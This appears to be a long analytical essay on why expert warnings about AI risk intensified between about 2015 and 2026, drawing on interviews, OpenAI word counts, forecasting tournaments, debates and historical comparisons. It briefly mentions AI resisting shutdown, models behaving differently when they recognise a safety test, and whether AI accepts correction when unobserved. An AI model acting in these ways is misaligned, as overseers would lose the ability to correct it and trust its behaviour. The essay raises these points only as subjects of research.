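Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used the topics they found to guide 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Most interviewees were managers, data scientists, researchers or software engineers, recruited through AI events on LinkedIn.

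People working in AI already disagreed about the speed of its development in 2021. Richard, a researcher (all names are pseudonyms), thought he had his ethics "covered" and saw no reason to keep discussing them. Anthis and colleagues found that people who considered moral questions settled tended to support faster development. Marco, who worked on AI policy, wanted more restraint and said self-regulation "isn't going to be enough". Darius, a data scientist, expected people to keep building larger systems "whether that's good or bad".

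By 2023, worry about the pace of change was stronger and more common. Marco joked that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Diana, a data scientist, said of a conversation with an AI system, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." Rebecca, a researcher, was "very disappointed with the regulators" for lagging behind.

Others remained relaxed. Davood, a data scientist, thought companies would struggle to sell untrustworthy AI, so he saw no conflict between ethics and profit. Sergio, a software engineer, said he would "switch off completely" when people used words like "catastrophic".

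The more cautious interviewees worried about harms including racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies. Wanting to slow down therefore did not necessarily mean fearing extinction, which also fits the motives of many people who signed the pause letter.

The interviews are good evidence that the argument about speed began before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that individuals changed sides. Anthis and colleagues did not count how many people favoured each position, and only 13 people took part in both years, so some of the difference between the years could be due to different people being interviewed.

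Their work also suggests why the number of warnings is a poor measure of caution. Somebody might write that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate the industry. People who repeat the message may drop the call for regulation, and the prediction alone can excite investors. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A topic model could group the full warning with the version that excites investors.

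### The word "safety" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied OpenAI's vocabulary. They counted how often certain terms appeared each year in 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They treated words such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one term.

| Mentions in website articles | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
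|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 11 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 2 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a fivefold rise in mentions of "safety" in 2023 and 2024. Their counts show a larger rise, with six times as many mentions in 2023 as in 2022 and almost eleven times as many in 2024. However, these are raw totals, which would also rise if a company published more articles.

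Comparing "safety" with the other terms gives a rough correction. "Safety" accounted for 33% of all mentions of the nine main terms in 2022 and 51% in 2024, so OpenAI's emphasis on it grew, but far less than elevenfold. The share was even higher in 2019, at 63%, when the company was writing about Safety Gym, a set of test environments for AI systems.

The use of the word "safety" also changed. From 2016 to 2018 it appeared rarely, in phrases such as "concrete safety problem". In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI was using it alongside risk, governance and committees, and by mid-2025 many of its uses were procedural, such as "safety check" and "safety testing". Mentioning safety checks implies that somebody is managing the danger, so a message can become calmer even as it mentions safety more often.

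The word "policy" is an even clearer example of how word counts can mislead. It appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any other year, but most of those uses were technical. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. The word later came to refer mainly to governance and compliance, so the 2017 peak is not evidence that OpenAI was most interested in regulation that year.

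Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in 3.8% of the website articles and 17.2% of the 180 research publications they checked. The difference suggests that OpenAI chose its vocabulary partly to suit its readers. The researchers also saw it as a sign of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation. The counts are weak evidence of ethics-washing, since a writer can discuss fairness or harm without using the word "ethics", and word counts are a poor measure of what a company does.

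### Hope, fear and expert opinion

| Study | Texts | Method | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | The New York Times, 1986–2016 | Human coding | Hope and fear both grew; optimism stayed ahead |
| Gilardi and colleagues | AI news, including 2023 | Sentiment and narratives | More articles, less positive coverage |
| Paluch | 14 American outlets, 2018–2024 | Word counts | Slightly darker tone, slightly more hopeful words about the future |
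| Anthis and colleagues | Newspapers and Twitter, 2018–2024; 57 interviews | Topic model and interviews | More worry about pace, continued disagreement about speed |
| Wilfley and colleagues | OpenAI, 2015–2025 | Word counts and close reading | Much more talk of safety, increasingly procedural |

Hope and fear clearly rose together until 2016. After that, the trend depends on the measure. Paluch found more hopeful language about the future in articles with a slightly darker tone, while Gilardi and his colleagues found less positive coverage. The number of articles also grew so much in 2023 that readers could have seen more of both hopeful and frightening stories even if the balance between them had stayed the same. None of these studies extends past July 2025, so they cannot show how the press treated the warnings of 2026.

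Press tone and expert opinion diverged at least twice, first in coverage of the 2009 panel and again in 2023. In 2023, articles on generative AI became less positive, while the average AI researcher became slightly less pessimistic.

News coverage, however, was closer than the extinction statement to the typical researcher's view of which dangers matter most. Existential risk was a small part of the coverage, and false information was the most widely shared concern among researchers in the 2023 survey. A historian who relied on newspapers might therefore miss how prominent extinction had become in researchers' joint statements by 2023.

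## Explanations for the change and tests of them

By 2023 many AI researchers were signing statements about human extinction, although the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome in the field's largest survey was the same as in 2016. An explanation of the change in tone therefore has to account for who spoke and when, as well as what people believed. Four causes are plausible, and each would produce a different pattern.

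| Explanation | When warnings should darken | Whose tone should change | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability surprise | Soon after unexpected advances, with shorter timelines | People who follow AI closely | Alarm during slow progress |
| Commercial competition | When companies start to race, with new complaints about racing | Company staff and people who watch the companies | Fear of a race before there was one |
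| Permission to speak | In sudden clusters, after a respected person goes first | People who already worried in private | No private worry beforehand |
| Organisation and funding | As institutes and grants grow | Recruits, grantees and conference guests | Alarm among people without such ties |

One event can fit several rows. ChatGPT surprised researchers, intensified competition and gave worried scientists an occasion to speak, all within a few months. Dates can rule out some explanations, but they rarely leave only one.

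### Capability surprise

Few people write down their expectations before an advance surprises them, but 169 specialists and superforecasters did so in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of these were about AI's abilities: three about results on sets of test questions and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

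These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they actually did.

The superforecasters were further off about AI progress than the specialists but less worried about catastrophe. Across the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about risk by 2100. But participants gave their risk estimates in 2022, so the tournament cannot show whether those most surprised by AI progress became alarmed later.

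The timing of individual changes is better evidence that surprise at AI's progress changed the tone. Hinton and Bengio both became alarmed after using systems that were better than they had expected, and researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that human-level AI would arrive 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022 had. Selman had already attributed the change of mood by 2015 to unexpected progress in machine perception. Surprise explains the new urgency well but the fear of extinction less well, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about extinction when most AI researchers found progress disappointing.

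### Commercial competition

Competition explains why people's complaints changed. The 2015 letter treated commercial investment as a healthy stimulus to research, the 2023 pause letter described an out-of-control race, and in 2026 company employees wrote that nobody could slow down alone. Surprise at AI's capabilities does not predict complaints about a race, since a single careful laboratory could also have made alarming progress.

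However, some people feared a race before ChatGPT. The 2017 Asilomar principles included a call for developers not to cut corners on safety, and AI professionals were already arguing about speed in the 2021 interviews. *Method, Mind, and Morality* treats such arguments as "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists promote rival descriptions of a technology, often while it is new. A word like "race" therefore partly describes the industry and partly reflects the speaker's choice of framing, so counting its uses would not measure how fierce the competition was.

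Commercial interest does not always produce darker warnings either. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the early 1970s, after a pivotal gene-cloning experiment. There, an industry grew while the warnings faded. Competition can deepen existing fear by taking away people's power to stop, but it probably doesn't create that fear by itself. The separate suspicion that companies warn in order to advertise fits executives better than the academics who spoke first.

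### Permission to speak

If people were waiting for permission to voice their worries, they must already have been worried. The anonymous 2022 survey is good evidence that many were. Nearly half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, months before Hinton left Google and almost a year before the extinction statement.

Warnings also clustered around departures. The extinction statement, which Hinton signed, appeared within a month of his departure from Google. In September 2026, colleagues backed Jacob Coxon within hours of his resignation. No new model came out in those hours, so a new advance in AI cannot explain the timing. They may simply have been responding to the news, but several described a concern they had held for some time.

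A 2023 debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute also bears on this explanation. The institute asked sceptical and worried participants which future events would most change their estimates of AI risk. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their peers changed their minds. People might follow their peers to fit in, or because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. The institute thought the second reason more likely but had not tested it. The question was also about what participants would believe rather than what they would dare to say in public. A better test would ask the same researchers the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names.

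### Organisation and funding

People worried about AI risk also built institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which has shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's foundations include effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper examines four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

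It illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from online forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company. The community grows by recruiting young people, some of whom later become the experts who answer surveys and sign letters. This organised recruitment changes the composition of the expert group even if nobody changes a settled opinion.

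Funding contributed to the change. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave grants to many organisations and people in this community. The exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved. If tone depended only on funding, losing such a large donor should have quietened the warnings, but they became much louder in spring 2023. This is only a rough test, because other donors remained and earlier grants had already paid for staff and research.

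The network's influence is easier to see in who took part. The Future of Life Institute organised three of the five main letters. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage that a reader quoted under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 debate, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the people for the worried side. Several pieces of evidence about expert concern that appear separate therefore come partly from the same network.

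Critics think this has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in escaping academia's faults may have lost some of its strengths. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" between this community and safety researchers who do not share its philosophy. But the number of peer-reviewed safety papers they collected also rose each year from 2016, which they assumed was partly due to the spread of deep learning. Some of the field's growth would probably have happened without the donors.

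Organisation explains well how the warnings spread, but it doesn't explain well why Hinton and Bengio joined in, since both were already at the top of their profession. Funding can also result from concern, because donors look for people who already share their worries. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would help separate cause from effect.

### Can argument alone change minds?

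People may also have become worried because they heard a good argument. Researchers have tested this directly and mostly found that experts are hard to persuade.

The 2022 tournament offered money for persuasive explanations as well as for accurate forecasts. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were carefully weighing evidence. They thought it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly when the outcome was too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The strongest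 believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

The tournament's format may partly explain the result. One participant complained about having to discuss complex subjects in comment threads, and another waited more than a week for replies. A reader of the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for the specialists and 19% for the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusual. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT was released.

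The 2023 debate was smaller and more intensive. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. Over eight weeks in April and May, they read, wrote and held video calls. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

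GPT-4 had come out weeks earlier, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates thought the danger had fallen because politicians and the public were now paying attention to it. A leap in capability can therefore reduce a well-informed person's worry by alerting other people to the danger.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would settle their dispute. The best candidate was whether evaluators would find that AI could operate independently and resist being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A worked example from the institute helps to explain why. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, which averages to her original 1%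 (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). The sign would more than triple her estimate, but she would still be far below the worried group.

Much of the disagreement concerned timing and definitions. The debate question covered only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. The two groups' final estimates on that question differed by a factor of more than 160. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

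The remaining difference was one of outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Both starting points are reasonable, and nothing learned about next year's models could show which is better.

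*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar division. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

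Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but his experiment gives this little support. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner about AI in the near future, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinion. The correlations were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI with almost any goal would seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and 87 got past the reading. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of how months of study might change opinions.

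The Harvard event of March 2026 is the exception, since many people there changed their answers. The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the effect, though, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before.

| Test | People | Exposure to argument | Change | Main weakness |
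|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 169 specialists and superforecasters | Four months of discussion | Few changed their minds | Many specialists dropped out |
| Structured debate, 2023 | 22 people who strongly disagreed | Eight weeks | Sceptics 0.10% to 0.12%; worried group 25% to 20% | Small, hand-picked groups |
| Expert survey, 2025 | 111 AI experts | One short reading | No significant effect | 10% response; brief exposure |
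| Harvard event, 2026 | 89 members of an audience | About an hour | Mean 50.5% to 56.9% | People chose to attend |

Nate Soares, who gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who questioned him on stage, wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and half of them are missing from the comparison. Those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second form. People who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may also have felt some pressure to agree, even on an anonymous form. The fall among self-described experts came from two of the ten. Nobody has reported whether the change lasted.

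Together the four tests suggest that arguments persuade newcomers more easily than experts. That fits the organisational explanation, in which clubs and forums reach people before they have settled opinions. Experts in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that after joint projects between scholars with opposing theories, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

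None of these tests lasted more than a few months, however, and an argument that fails to persuade someone at first can still determine what they conclude when the evidence arrives. Bengio recalled hearing colleagues' warnings for years before ChatGPT persuaded him. Yudkowsky, by his own account, did change his mind through argument.

### Recombinant DNA: alarm, then relaxation

In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their research, as signers of the pause letter later asked AI companies to do. The biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a harmless microbe might acquire resistance to antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer. Paul Berg and seven colleagues, who met at MIT that April, asked scientists in an open letter to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of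 Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

The conference on recombinant DNA met in February 1975 at Asilomar, where AI researchers later met in 2009 and 2017. It brought together about 150 scientists, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. They had little data, and decided over the objections of some prominent participants that the research should continue under strict guidelines. Governments adopted the guidelines and gradually relaxed them. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that they knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology, so the scientists who had seen no risk at all had been right. By then most of the experiments were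 unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

Berg and Singer helped to organise the conference whose caution they praised, so they were judging their own work. People worried about AI have also studied the case. MIRI published a 67-page study of it by Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the study was meant to check whether scientists really had spotted a danger early and acted on it.

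If AI followed the same course, alarm would peak while researchers were ignorant and fade as they learned more. So far the reverse has happened, since many of the recent warnings cite experiments and incidents with actual systems. The comparison also fails in three other ways:

- A bacterium cannot recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, whereas advanced AI models often can.
- Twenty years of safe experiments are good evidence about the next experiment of the same kind. A safe year with one AI model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor.
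- The biologists paused before their field had a large industry. AI companies would have to give up revenue and risk losing their lead.

The case still shows that expert alarm is not proof of danger. Berg and his colleagues were leading scientists with no product to sell, and the harm they feared did not occur.

### Climate science: erring on the side of least drama

Climate scientists seem to have erred towards understatement, although critics often accused them of exaggerating to win attention and research money. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections with later measurements and found that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year.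 Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. None of the panel's projections included the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Fear of being called alarmist may add to the effect.

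The errors went in both directions. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and its later temperature projections were roughly right. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg disputed the claim that scientists had got climate change badly wrong, and said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. His objection is compatible with the narrower finding of Brysse and colleagues, because projections can be sound overall but too low for sea level.

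A similar restraint among AI researchers would help to explain why the 2009 panel was calm and why most technical papers before 2020 did not mention extinction. It would also support the idea that people were waiting for permission to speak. But climate researchers can correct a projection within a decade or two using satellite and tide gauge measurements, and there is no such way yet to test a forecast of extinction by 2100. Restraint is also a habit of scientists writing assessments, and there is little reason to expect it from a campaign group or a chief executive. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts, which does not fit a pattern of restraint.

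Neither case supports a general rule about expert warnings, because biologists overestimated a danger and climate scientists underestimated one. Anyone who cites only one of them has probably already decided whether to believe the warnings about AI.

### Promises, threats and truth

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future affect the present. A promise that AI will cure diseases can attract investors, students and government money. Once people have committed to it, they have a reason to keep others believing the promise, and rivals feel they have to catch up. A threat can have the same effect. "AI will cure cancer" and "AI could kill everyone" both present AI as immensely powerful, and an investor may take only that from either claim.

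This helps to explain why hope and fear about AI grew together in the press until 2016, and how Sam Altman could credit Yudkowsky's warnings with helping to inspire OpenAI. It also applies to safety research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the field as attracting large sums for an "implied promise" that people can deploy advanced AI while reducing its gravest risks. That promise would attract donors only if they believed that AI was dangerous and that it could be made safe.

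The objection is that none of this bears on whether a warning is true. Smoke alarm makers profit from talk of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The biologists of 1974 both expected great benefits for medicine and feared new diseases. The benefits arrived later than predicted, and the diseases did not appear. Climate scientists were accused of frightening people for money, but the sea rose faster than they had projected.

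Knowing who gains from a warning can explain why it spread, why it took the form it did and why some people heard it before others. Judging whether the warning is true requires a different kind of evidence, such as whether AI systems still accept correction when they have no reason to think anyone is watching.
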